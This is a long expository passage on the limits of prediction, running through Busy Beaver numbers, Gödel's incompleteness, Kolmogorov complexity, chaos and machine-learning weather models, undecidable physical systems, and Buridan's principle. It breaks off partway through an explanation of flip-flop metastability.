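AI systems have begun to find such rules. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge built a system around the Gemini model that found rules for 11 more six-state machines and proved them in Lean. The rules resemble Collatz problems, and it is still not known whether the 11 machines stop.

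### Gödel's theorems and machines that search for a contradiction

Larger machines can encode famous open problems. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A machine can test these even numbers one by one and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Blanchard and colleagues report that a machine with 25 states can do this, so anyone who knew BB(25) could in principle settle the conjecture by running the machine for that many steps. A machine can also search for a contradiction in mathematics itself, and Gödel's theorems then apply to its behaviour.

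Both theorems apply to any consistent theory that can prove basic facts about arithmetic and whose axioms an algorithm can list. There is always some arithmetical statement that such a theory can neither prove nor refute (the first theorem), and the theory cannot prove its own consistency (the second theorem).

Gödel gave every statement and every proof a code number, which turns claims about proofs into claims about whole numbers. He then constructed a statement G that is true exactly when the theory has no proof of G. If the theory did prove G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, because checking a proof is a finite calculation. That would contradict G. A consistent theory therefore does not prove G, so G is true. If the theory proves only truths about whole numbers, it does not refute G either. J. Barkley Rosser later found a more complicated statement for which consistency alone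 rules out both proof and refutation.

The second theorem comes from carrying out part of this argument inside the theory. The theory can prove "if this theory is consistent, then it has no proof of G". If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove that it has no proof of G. But that statement is equivalent to G, which the theory cannot prove, so the theory cannot prove its own consistency.

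Let Z be a machine that generates the proofs of ZFC and stops if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. Like the search encoded in Shiraishi's quantum system, Z runs forever if ZFC is consistent, but in that case ZFC cannot prove that Z runs forever.

Suppose that ZFC is consistent, that Z has k states, and that ZFC can prove BB(k) equals some number b. ZFC can prove the result of any finite calculation, so it can also prove that Z does not stop within its first b steps. Together, these would prove in ZFC that Z never stops, and hence that ZFC is consistent, which contradicts the second incompleteness theorem. So if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove the value of BB(k). The same holds for BB(n) for any larger n, because adding unused states to Z does not change what it does.

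Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, were the first to write out a fairly small machine of this kind. It has 7,910 states. Instead of generating proofs, it searches for a counterexample to a statement about graphs by the logician Harvey Friedman, whose truth would imply that ZFC is consistent. The result assumes that a theory stronger than ZFC is consistent. It also relies on a proof that Friedman has not published, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, which records how later programmers reduced the number of states:

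| States | Date | Who found it | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Yedidia and Aaronson | None listed |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | None listed |
| 636 | August 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | None listed |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew Wade | None listed |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | None listed |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, with ChatGPT | Rocq |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT | Rocq |
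| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | Rocq |

Blanchard and colleagues described the machines with 636 and 432 states as awaiting verification. Checking matters because one wrong entry in a table of hundreds of states could change what the machine does. For the three smallest machines, people used AI models to write formal proofs, and Rocq checked the proofs.

ZFC can prove the value of BB(5), and the first value it cannot prove lies between BB(6) and BB(215). Scott Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that it is no later than BB(20). After the records of June 2025, he guessed in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that it might come as early as n = 7, 8 or 9.

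BB(215) is still one definite whole number. There are finitely many machines with 215 states, and each either stops or does not, so one of the finite runs is the longest. ZFC proves that such a number exists, but it cannot prove any statement of the form "BB(215) = b" if it is consistent.

A theory with more axioms may prove that Z runs forever. Most mathematicians who rely on ZFC already believe that it is consistent, and adding this belief as an axiom makes a one-line proof possible. The new theory cannot prove its own consistency, however, so there is another machine whose behavior it cannot settle. Matthew House has built a 493-state machine that even a much stronger theory, ZFC with an extra axiom about very large infinite sets, cannot settle. Adding the true value of BB(215) as an axiom would also settle the 215-state machine, but nobody could justify that number without first knowing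 whether the machine stops.

### Kolmogorov complexity

BB(n) measures how long a small program can run before stopping. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently studied a related quantity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given string s and then stops. This length is called the Kolmogorov complexity of s, written K(s).

A string that repeats "01" half a million times has low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record can print it. Switching from one programming language to another changes a string's complexity by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language will run in the other if we add an interpreter, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on the string.

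Most strings are nearly incompressible. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 programs shorter than n bits, so there is at least one n-bit string that no shorter program produces. By the same counting argument, fewer than one string in a thousand can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

No algorithm can compute K(s) for every string. The proof comes from a paradox that Bertrand Russell attributed to G. G. Berry, a librarian at Oxford. Consider "the smallest whole number that nobody can name in fewer than twenty words". This phrase has thirteen words and appears to name the number. The paradox depends on the vague word "name", but if we replace naming with printing by a program, we get a valid proof. Suppose a routine K computes the complexity of any string. Then we can write this program:

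```
for each string s, shortest first:
    if K(s) > 1,000,000:
        print s and stop
```

Strings with complexity above a million exist, so the program eventually prints one. But the program consists of the routine K and a few extra lines. If it is shorter than a million bits, it prints a string that no program of that length can print, which is a contradiction. If it is longer, we can raise the threshold to a billion or a trillion. Each extra zero adds only a few bits to the program, so the threshold eventually exceeds the program's length in bits.

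We cannot compute K(s) by running every program shorter than s to see which ones print s, because some of those programs run forever and we cannot always tell which. With a perfect halting tester, this method would work.

### Chaitin's bound

Chaitin used the same argument to show a limit on what can be proved. Suppose a theory is consistent, has axioms that an algorithm can list, and can verify finite calculations, as ZFC can. Then there is a number L such that the theory cannot prove "K(s) > L" for any particular string s.

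The proof uses a program that generates the theory's proofs until it finds one of a statement of the form "K(s) > L", and then prints that s. The program has to contain the theory's axioms and rules, the number L and a few instructions. Since L takes very few bits to write down, we can choose an L larger than the program's length in bits. If the search succeeded, the program would print s, so K(s) would be less than L. The theory could prove that the program prints s, which would contradict its theorem that K(s) > L, so a consistent theory has no such theorem.

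Yet "K(s) > L" is true of all but finitely many strings. If a string is generated by L + 21 coin tosses, the probability that it is true of that string is greater than 999,999 in a million. The theory can prove that K(s) > L for nearly all strings of this length, but it cannot prove it for any particular one.

The size of L for ZFC depends on the programming language. Chaitin wanted someone to program the axioms of set theory so that the limit could be stated as an explicit number of bits. Yedidia and Aaronson offered the length of their machine's description, 157,819 bits, as an answer. Later machines are far smaller, so a similar calculation today would give a lower figure.

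Chaitin concluded more broadly that a theory cannot prove theorems containing more information than its axioms. This is false if a theorem's information means its Kolmogorov complexity, since even a weak theory proves s = s for every string s, however complex. Panu Raatikainen also objected in 1998 that L depends on the choice of programming language and so does not measure a theory's strength.

### Chaitin's Omega

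Chaitin also defined a single number whose digits contain the answers to the halting problem. It requires a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of another, just as no complete telephone number is the beginning of a longer one. A computer reading a program bit by bit then knows where the program ends. Omega is a sum over all programs p that stop, where |p| is the length of p in bits:

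Ω = Σ 2^(−|p|)

Ω (Omega) is the chance that we produce a program that stops if we choose each bit by tossing a coin. A 3-bit program that stops contributes 1/8 to Ω, because three tosses produce it with that probability.

Suppose a toy language had only four programs: 0, 10, 110 and 111. If 0 and 110 stop while the other two run forever, then Ω = 1/2 + 1/8, which is 0.101 in binary. Someone who knew these three digits could find out which programs stop by running all four side by side. Once 0 and 110 have stopped, the total is 0.100 + 0.001 = 0.101. If either of the others stopped later, it would add at least 0.001 and push the total above Ω, so neither ever stops.

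The procedure for a real language is the same. Let Ωₙ be the number given by the first n binary digits of Ω, so that Ω is less than Ωₙ + 2⁻ⁿ.

1. Run all programs side by side, by giving the first program one step, then the first two programs a step each, then the first three, and so on.
2. Whenever a program p stops, add 2^(−|p|) to a running total.
3. Wait until the total reaches Ωₙ. This must happen, because the total gets as close to Ω as we like and Ω is larger than Ωₙ.
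4. Conclude that every program of up to n bits that is still running will run forever. If one of them stopped, it would add at least 2⁻ⁿ, and the total would exceed Ω.

An algorithm that produced all the digits of Ω would therefore decide the halting problem, so Ω is uncomputable. The running total gives improving lower bounds for Ω, but there is no general way to calculate how close a given total is. Even someone who knew the first n digits would have to wait for the running total to reach them. This takes at least as long as the longest run of any program of up to n bits that eventually stops, and that time, like BB(n), grows faster than any computable function.

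Researchers can still find some of the digits, just as they can find some values of BB(n). In 2002 Cristian Calude, Michael Dinneen and Chi-Kou Shu calculated the first 64 bits of Ω for one machine by combining a computer search with mathematical proofs. The bits begin 0000001000000100, so this Ω, the probability that a random program for that machine stops, is slightly less than 0.0079.

The figure applies only to their machine, since each suitable programming language has its own Ω. Robert Solovay showed in 2000 that one can design a language for which ZFC cannot determine even the first bit of Ω, provided ZFC proves only true statements about whole numbers. Under the same condition, ZFC can determine only finitely many bits of Ω for any suitable language.

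### Compression and tests of randomness

Compressing a file gives an upper bound on its complexity. If a program shrinks a one-megabyte file to 300 kilobytes, the file's complexity is at most 300 kilobytes plus the length of the program that unpacks it. A better compressor may lower the bound. But by Chaitin's theorem, a fixed set of axioms cannot prove that any file's complexity is above some constant L, so for large files that are hard to compress, nobody can expect a proof that the best compression so far is close to the smallest possible. This rarely matters to engineers, who need files that are small enough to store or send, and can measure whether they are.

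It is harder to certify that a string is random, meaning that no program shorter than the string prints it. Suppose a test approved infinitely many strings, all of them random. A short program could then search for the first approved string longer than a billion bits and print it. That program would be shorter than the string, so the string would not be random, which is a contradiction. A test that approves only random strings can therefore approve only finitely many.

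Practical tests of randomness check for particular patterns, such as too many 1s or blocks that recur too often. A string that passes may still come from a very short program. The binary digits of π pass the usual tests, and so does the output of a good pseudorandom generator, which can expand a 256-bit starting value into a gigabyte of data. An attacker who learns the starting value can reproduce all of the data.

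Engineers who need unpredictable bits for encryption keys therefore also examine where the bits come from. They might use electrical noise in a circuit and estimate from its physics how well an attacker could predict each bit. They still test the output, because a test can reveal a faulty source, such as one stuck at 0.

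## Physical systems that cannot be predicted

Every measurement has some error, so nobody can copy the state of a physical system exactly, whereas anyone who learns the starting value of a pseudorandom generator can, because it is a finite string of bits. The error often hardly matters. For example, if two trains run at the same steady speed and one starts a metre ahead, it is still a metre ahead an hour later. In a chaotic system, such differences grow exponentially until a forecast is no better than a guess.

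### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Suppose two copies of a chaotic system start a tiny distance δ₀ apart. While the distance remains small, it grows to about δ₀e^(λt) after time t. The number λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow, and they double every (ln 2)/λ units of time. A forecast is useful until its error reaches Δ, the largest error the user can tolerate. Setting δ₀e^(λt) equal to Δ and solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

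t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

How far ahead a forecast is useful depends on the logarithm of the measurement error δ₀, so even a great improvement in measurement extends this horizon only modestly. Suppose errors in a temperature forecast double every day and the user can tolerate an error of 3 degrees. An initial error of 0.1 degrees gives a horizon of 4.9 days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate extend it to 14.9 days, and another thousandfold improvement extends it to 24.8 days. Each thousandfold improvement adds about ten days because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

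A computer's rounding errors can have the same effect. The logistic map is a rule that replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x) at each step. Most programs store such numbers in double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits. A run that starts at 0.75 stays there, because 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75. The next larger number that double precision can store is 0.75 + 2⁻⁵³, and a run from there soon behaves very differently:

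| Step | Run from 0.75 | Run from 0.75 + 2⁻⁵³ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.7500000000000001 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.7500000001 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.7501 | 0.00012 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.863 | 0.113 |
| 53 | 0.75 | 0.012 | 0.738 |

For this map λ is ln 2 per step, so the formula gives 49.7 steps for the gap to reach 0.1, which agrees with the table. The value 0.75 is unusual because the map leaves it unchanged. From almost any other starting value, both runs vary irregularly between 0 and 1, but the gap between them still doubles at each step on average. Quadruple precision, which keeps 113 binary digits, would delay the separation by only 60 steps.

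### Lorenz's limit on weather forecasts

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that there may be a limit to how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted, however precisely its initial state is measured. The formula implies no such limit, since in it a better measurement always extends the forecast, if only a little. Errors in small features such as clouds grow much faster than errors in large ones such as storm systems, and they spread from small features to larger ones. In Lorenz's model, forecasts of individual clouds fail after about an hour, those of ordinary weather systems after a few days, and those of the largest patterns after a few weeks.

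The European weather centre ECMWF gives a short version of the argument in its slides *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017). It adds up the times an error takes to spread from features of one size to features twice as large. Suppose the energy of the wind at wavenumber k (the number of waves in a given distance) is proportional to k^(−5/3), as is typical of turbulence. The time for each doubling in size is then proportional to the size raised to the power 2/3, so each step takes 0.63 times as long as the next larger one. If the last step took five days, the steps before it would take 3.1 days, 2.0 days, and so on, working backwards. This infinite series adds up to 13.5 days. Measuring ever smaller features would add ever shorter steps at the beginning, but could not extend the forecast beyond that total.

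The result depends on how energy is distributed between large and small features. If the energy were proportional to k⁻³, every step would take the same time and finer measurements would always help. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's model is that it combined equations for two-dimensional flow with the k^(−5/3) pattern at the scale of ordinary weather systems. Measured winds are closer to k⁻³ at that scale and follow k^(−5/3) only below a few hundred kilometres.

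However, more realistic simulations also support a finite limit. Selz and Craig's *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* describes how the limit arises in these simulations. Tiny errors grow fastest where moist air rises and forms clouds, and they scramble the cloud pattern within 6 to 12 hours. Waves in the air then spread the errors, which grow until they affect planetary patterns after about two weeks. Meteorologists often use the term "butterfly effect" for this finite limit rather than for chaos in general.

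The two-week figure is older than Lorenz's argument. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who used an early atmospheric model in which errors doubled every five days. Lorenz (1975) wrote that the theory guarantees that predictability is eventually lost but "says nothing about the rate". Later simulations gave limits of 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics.

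Today's forecasts are not yet close to this limit. Some of their initial errors are in large features, and these errors grow directly instead of spreading up from clouds. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that such large-scale errors dominated in simulations of two winter storms. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the butterfly effect would become the main constraint only if initial errors fell to about a tenth of their present size. Until then, better measurements should extend forecasts roughly as the formula predicts.

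### Machine-learning weather models

Conventional weather models calculate the motion of the air from physical equations. Since 2023, neural networks trained on about forty years of reconstructed past weather have matched or beaten these models on many measures, using far less computing time. But the networks seem to lack the butterfly effect. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran Huawei's Pangu-Weather from almost identical starting states and found that the differences between the forecasts grew only slowly.

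In 2026 Selz and Craig repeated the test on six networks, using differences a thousandth the size of the normal uncertainty in the starting state. In some networks, the differences did not grow rapidly at first. In others they did, but the growth came from numerical noise, and in some of these it depended on the type of processor. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that generate a range of possible forecasts. Errors in these models spread to larger scales, but the models reproduced the rapid growth of small errors poorly. Both 2026 studies used a single starting date, 26 June 2021.

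*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the missing butterfly effect to training data that leave out small, fast motions. Pangu-Weather has separate networks that advance the forecast by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. With the 24-hour network, forecasts were useful for 9.3 days and small errors grew slowly. With the 1-hour network, small errors grew much faster, as in a physical model, but forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

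Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same trade-off in an artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on complete data reproduced the rapid growth of small errors, but they forecast the slow variables about seven times less accurately than networks trained on only the slow variables, sampled at longer intervals. The less complete data seem to let a network learn the average effect of the fast variables without the errors they bring.

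Vonich and Hakim used such a network, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, to question the two-week limit. They ran a forecast from a past date, compared it with the actual weather, and calculated how to change each number in the starting state to reduce the error. They repeated this many times over progressively longer periods. For 732 starting times in 2020, the adjustments reduced the squared error at ten days by 86% on average. In 61 cases with a longer adjustment period, the forecasts remained useful by the usual threshold for 27.5 days and showed detectable skill until day 33.

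The method requires data on the weather it is trying to predict, so these runs were not ordinary forecasts. Vonich and Hakim argued that the runs still show that suitable starting states exist, and that errors in small features may have little effect on large ones. But an adjusted starting state can also compensate for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, its error on day four fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

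A later experiment by the same researchers weakened their case. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself. A correction with 90,112 adjustable numbers, about 0.25% as many as GraphCast has, also reduced the ten-day error by 86%. A close match to past weather therefore does not show that the starting state has become more accurate. Some of the improvement may also come from fitting the one outcome the researchers already knew. They now describe their earlier interpretation of the 30-day runs as uncertain.

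The networks provide little evidence against Lorenz's limit because they lack the rapid error growth that would cause it. Their success shows that a model can forecast large weather patterns well without simulating that growth. The evidence for the limit comes from theory and physics-based simulations, and its exact length is uncertain. Daily weather forecasts issued before the events that stayed accurate well beyond two weeks would be much stronger evidence against it.

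### A particle that carries out a computation

Measurement error limits how far ahead anyone can predict a chaotic system. Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, showed that for some systems even exact knowledge of the starting state is not enough to predict long-term behavior. Moore's example was a single particle moving in three dimensions, whose path can simulate any Turing machine.

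Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* describes the design as a pinball machine whose bumpers carry out the steps of a program. The ball's position encodes the tape's contents. The symbols from the scanned cell rightwards form the binary digits of a number x, and those to its left, nearest first, form the digits of a number y. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a square.

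Each operation of the Turing machine then becomes a simple movement of the point:

1. To replace a scanned 1 with a 0, subtract 1/2 from x. To replace a 0 with a 1, add 1/2.
2. To move the head one square to the right, remove the first digit of x and put it at the front of y. If x is 0.11 and y is 0.01, they become 0.1 and 0.101.
3. To change the machine's internal state, send the point to a different square, with one square for each state.

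Moving the head doubles distances in one direction and halves them in the other. Curved bumpers can do this by spreading nearby paths apart or bringing them together. The ball passes through the bumpers once for each step of the program, and they send it out of the box if and only if the program stops. No algorithm can determine in every case whether a program will stop, so no algorithm can determine in every case whether the ball will leave the box.

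The doubling also makes the system chaotic, since an error in the hundredth digit of x reaches the first digit after 99 moves to the right. But the undecidability remains even without any error. If the input is finite, x and y are fractions that we can write down exactly, and a computer can calculate the ball's position after any given number of bounces. It still cannot determine in every case whether the ball will eventually leave.

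### Materials, fluids and billiards

Later researchers found undecidable questions in systems that physicists already studied. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, considered the energy needed to lift a material out of its lowest energy state. A material is "gapped" if this takes at least some fixed amount of energy, and "gapless" if arbitrarily small amounts are enough. The gap largely determines how the material behaves at low temperatures.

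Cubitt and colleagues designed an imaginary material, a flat grid of quantum particles whose interactions encode a Turing machine. Its lowest-energy state combines all the steps of the computation. According to Quanta Magazine, the material has a spectral gap if the computation stops and no gap if it runs forever. An algorithm that could identify every gapped material would therefore solve the halting problem. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018) extended the result from grids to chains of particles.

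Fluids can also compute. In 2021 Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas designed a steady three-dimensional flow that satisfies simplified equations and simulates a Turing machine. The starting position of a floating object encodes the program's input, and the object reaches a certain region only if the program stops. So no algorithm can determine, for every starting position, whether the object will reach that region. In 2025 Miranda and Isaac Ramos reported a similar result for billiards, in which a ball moves in straight lines and bounces off the walls of a flat table.

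All these results require something infinite. Moore's ball and Miranda's duck need infinitely precise positions, while the quantum material needs an infinite number of particles. If we could place a ball in a box a metre wide to within 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, each coordinate would hold only about 33 binary digits. That is enough for a very short tape, and the halting problem is decidable for a machine with so little memory. Wolpert, who studies the limits of knowledge at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that the results are profound but "ultimately have no implications for humans".

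Moore disagrees, because scientists rely on infinite models to understand finite things. Oceanographers, for instance, treat water as a continuous fluid because nobody can follow every molecule. The results do limit what scientists can learn from such models. Physicists cannot reliably extrapolate the gap from small grids in Cubitt and colleagues' materials, because the answer becomes apparent only when the grid is large enough to hold the whole computation, and no algorithm can calculate a sufficient size in every case. This rules out a general method for all materials but does not prevent physicists from calculating the gap of a particular one, such as copper.

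### Wolpert's argument

In 2008 David Wolpert published an argument that no device inside a universe can correctly predict everything in it. Unlike Moore's argument, Wolpert's doesn't require anything infinite.

A device that makes predictions must report them through some physical state. Suppose it turns on a lamp for "yes" and leaves it off for "no". The lamp is part of the universe, so we can ask the device, "Will your lamp be off at noon?" and require the answer at noon. If the lamp is on, the answer is "yes, it will be off", which is wrong. If the lamp is off, the answer is "no, it will not be off", which is also wrong. A faster computer, more memory or different laws of physics would not help.

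Wolpert also showed that two devices cannot both predict each other perfectly if people can choose each device's question independently. Suppose each device answers with a lamp, where on means yes and off means no. Device A is asked whether B's lamp will be on, and device B is asked whether A's lamp will be off. A is right only if the two lamps match, and B is right only if they differ, so at least one is wrong. A universe can therefore contain at most one device that predicts all the others correctly.

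The argument does not rule out most useful predictions. The device may correctly predict every eclipse for the next thousand years, and a second device may correctly predict the first device's lamp. Wolpert proved only that each device has at least one question it cannot answer correctly, and that question may have no practical importance.

### Control without a long forecast

Engineers can often keep a system near a target without knowing far in advance what it will do. They use feedback, which means measuring the system repeatedly and correcting each deviation before it grows large.

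A weight sits on top of a light rod one metre long, which is hinged to a cart. If the cart stays still, a small tilt θ grows according to θ″ = gθ, where θ″ is the acceleration of the tilt and g is 9.81. The growth rate λ is √9.81, or 3.13 per second, so the tilt soon doubles every 0.22 seconds. A rod released from rest at 0.1 degrees reaches 10 degrees in 1.7 seconds. Reducing the initial tilt a thousandfold delays this by only 2.2 seconds. Nobody could place the rod accurately enough for it to stay up unaided for a minute.

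Now let a motor accelerate the cart in the direction the rod is leaning. An acceleration of a changes the equation to θ″ = gθ − a. The controller measures the tilt θ and its rate of change θ′, and sets

a = 18.81θ + 6θ′

With this correction the equation becomes θ″ = −9θ − 6θ′, and the tilt shrinks instead of growing. A tilt of 1 degree falls to 0.2 degrees after one second and to less than 0.02 degrees after two. The cart is still rolling then, so a practical controller also measures the cart's position and speed and brings it back.

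The controller doesn't need to predict disturbances either. If a steady breeze adds 0.1 radians per second squared to the rod's acceleration, the rod settles at a tilt of 0.1/9 radians, or about 0.6 degrees. An engineer who knows the strongest likely breeze can therefore calculate a limit on the tilt for the whole afternoon. Nobody can predict where the cart will be at three o'clock, because that depends on every gust until then, but this doesn't matter if the aim is to keep the rod upright.

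Feedback works only if corrections arrive in time and are strong enough. During a delay of 0.2 seconds, roughly a person's reaction time, the tilt of a one-metre rod grows by a factor of about 1.9. For a ten-centimetre rod the factor is about 7, which is why a pencil is much harder to balance on a hand than a broom. A motor that can accelerate the cart by at most 1 metre per second squared cannot recover a one-metre rod that is at rest and tilted more than about 5.8 degrees from vertical.

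NASA used the same method to fly the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings that first flew in 1984. The aircraft was so unstable that a pilot could not have controlled it unaided, so its computers adjusted the control surfaces up to 40 times a second.

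## Circuits that cannot decide in bounded time

Many devices must turn a smoothly varying quantity into a yes or a no before a deadline, and no design can guarantee that such a device will always choose in time. A computer, for instance, has to register whether a key press came before or after the latest tick of its clock, the regular signal that sets the pace for its circuits. The controller that balances a rod on a cart avoids this problem because it never has to choose between alternatives. A slightly larger tilt just produces a slightly larger correction. The argument that no design can guarantee a timely choice comes from an old puzzle about a hungry ass and two bales of hay.

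### Buridan's Principle

The puzzle takes its name from the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan. An ass stands midway between two identical bales and starves because it has no reason to prefer either one. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport turned this into a claim about physics in a paper he wrote in 1984 and published much later. Lamport (2012), in *Buridan’s Principle*, argued that nothing can make a discrete decision within a bounded time if the input has a continuous range of values. In other words, four conditions cannot all hold:

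1. The input is continuous, like the time of a key press, which can take any value in a range.
2. The outcome is discrete. The device must end in one of a few separate states, and different inputs lead to different ones.
3. There is a fixed deadline.
4. The device behaves continuously. Its state at any given moment depends on the input without jumps, so a small enough change in the input changes that state as little as we like.

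To prove this for the ass, put one bale at position 0 and the other at position 1. Let A_t(x) be the position, after t seconds, of an ass that starts at x. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so A_t(0) = 0 and A_t(1) = 1. By the fourth condition, A_t(x) varies continuously as x goes from 0 to 1, so it takes every value in between. For some starting point, the ass is therefore still between the bales after t seconds. This holds for every t, including times long enough for the ass to starve. By continuity, the ass is also still between the bales if it starts close enough to that point, so it starves from a whole interval of starting positions.

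The interval can be extremely narrow. Suppose the bales are 10 metres apart and the ass's distance from the midpoint doubles every minute. An ass that starts one metre from the midpoint reaches the hay in 2.3 minutes. One that is still walking after an hour must have started within 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres of the midpoint, less than a hundredth of the width of a proton. Lamport explains that we don't see starved asses because the fatal range, though it exists, is too narrow for anyone to place an ass in it, even on purpose.

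Some decisions have much shorter deadlines. Suppose a driver stops at an unguarded railway crossing and goes over when it seems safe, and a train reaches the crossing at noon. A driver who arrives at 11:00 is across by noon, and one who arrives at 12:01 is still on the near side. The car's position at noon varies continuously with its arrival time, so for some arrival times in between, the car is on the track when the train comes. In practice, such a driver would start to cross, hesitate, and perhaps switch between brake and accelerator. A barrier makes this less likely but cannot rule it out, because it may come down on a car whose driver is hesitating. Lamport suspects that some real accidents happen this way, but nobody knows whether they happen once a year or once in an eon.

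People can escape the principle by giving up one of its conditions. A driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road can remove the deadline by braking so that he always stops short of it. He may then take a long time to choose between left and right, but he will not hit the tree. Someone who cannot choose between chocolate and vanilla ice cream can make the outcome continuous by ordering half of each.

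But a continuous choice is not always enough. An aircraft can pass a balloon on the left, on the right, above, below, or at any angle in between. Suppose it cannot stop, and that if it starts far enough off in any direction, it passes the balloon on that side. Then a large loop of starting positions leads to a loop of passing points around the balloon. If we shrink the first loop to a single point, the second also shrinks to a point and must cross the balloon on the way, so some starting position leads to a collision.

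### Default rules, noise and discrete states

A default rule such as "if in doubt, stop" does not remove the problem, though people who hear of the principle often suggest one. The driver must still decide whether he is in doubt, and doubt comes in degrees. The proof applies to any continuous device, however it reaches its decision, so adding a default rule only moves the borderline. In a note on *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport mentions a 2008 newspaper article that proposed settling very close elections by coin toss, to avoid lawsuits over the exact count. Under that rule, the lawsuits would be over whether the vote was close enough for a coin toss.

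Noise will not always end the indecision either. Tiny vibrations stop anyone from balancing a ball on a knife edge, and Lamport accepts that noise likewise stops anyone from starving the ass deliberately, but the ass can still starve by accident. If the ball starts at a random position, a vibration is as likely to keep it from falling as to make it fall. Noise therefore changes which inputs cause a long delay without removing such inputs.

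Electrical engineers objected that an argument about continuity could not apply to a flip-flop, the circuit that stores one bit, because it has only two stable states. Lamport and Palais (2017), in *On the Glitch Phenomenon*, first submitted to a journal in 1976, replied that we should look at the flip-flop's output over time instead of its final state. Suppose a device sends a positive pulse for one answer and a negative pulse for the other. As the input approaches the borderline from either side, the pulse for that side comes later and later, with no limit on the delay, and at the borderline no pulse ever comes.

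Lamport and Palais count two outputs as close if they are nearly equal over a long period. By this measure, a pulse that comes after a year is close to no pulse, so the output passes from positive to negative without a jump. If every pulse had to come within an hour, the possible outputs would fall into two separate groups, and a gradual change in the input could not take a continuous device from one group to the other. Some inputs must therefore cause a delay of more than an hour, and the same argument works for any limit.

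### Whether physical devices are continuous

The fourth condition is an assumption about physics. It can be proved mathematically if well-behaved ordinary differential equations describe the device. Lamport and Palais knew of no equally general result for partial differential equations, which describe quantities that vary across space as well as time.

The assumption is least certain for quantum measurement. Schrödinger's equation, the basic law of quantum mechanics, is continuous, but measuring an electron's spin along a chosen direction gives only "up" or "down". Lamport considered a device meant to exploit this. The signal controls a magnet that sets an electron's spin. The electron then passes a second magnet, which deflects it up or down into one of two detectors. If the signal is halfway between 0 and 1, nobody can predict the spin, but it seems the electron must still hit one of the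 detectors within a fixed time.

The device fails because the electron may move too fast. To get an answer by the deadline, the experimenter must start the electron within a limited region, and by Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, it then has some chance of moving very fast. The second magnet barely deflects a fast enough electron, which flies between the detectors. The electrons' paths therefore form a continuous spread with two peaks, and classifying an electron near the middle is the same kind of decision as before.

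Lamport admits that this is one example and that he has no general argument for quantum measurement, though he cites a later analysis of the same apparatus that agrees with him. In 1991 James Anderson and Mohamed Gouda also derived the problem for computer circuits without assuming continuity. No experiment could show that a decision takes unbounded time, since a device that has been stuck for a week might still finish within a year. Lamport and Palais therefore concluded only that if continuous equations describe a device closely, it must occasionally take far longer than usual to decide. This is all engineers need, and it does not require the equations to be exactly true.

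### Metastability in a flip-flop

Most steps inside a computer avoid the problem because their inputs are discrete. One range of voltages stands for 0 and another for 1, and the clock ensures that circuits read a stored bit only after its voltage has settled in one of these ranges. But the clock does not control when someone presses a key, when a network message arrives, or when data comes from a part of the chip that runs on a different clock. These signals may change just as a flip-flop samples them.

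A flip-flop holds its bit in a loop of two inverters, circuits that turn a high voltage into a low one and vice versa. Each inverter's output is the other's input, so the loop is stable with either output high and the other low. It also has an unstable balance point, where both outputs are at the same middle voltage. While the flip-flop is taking in a new value, the incoming signal drives the loop. At the clock tick, a switch disconnects the signal from the loop. If the signal was changing at that moment, both outputs may be near the middle voltage, and the flip-flop is then called metastable.

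Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, calculates how a flip-flop leaves it. Let V be the difference between the two output voltages. Near the balance point, each inverter amplifies any small difference and passes it round the loop, so V grows in proportion to its present size:

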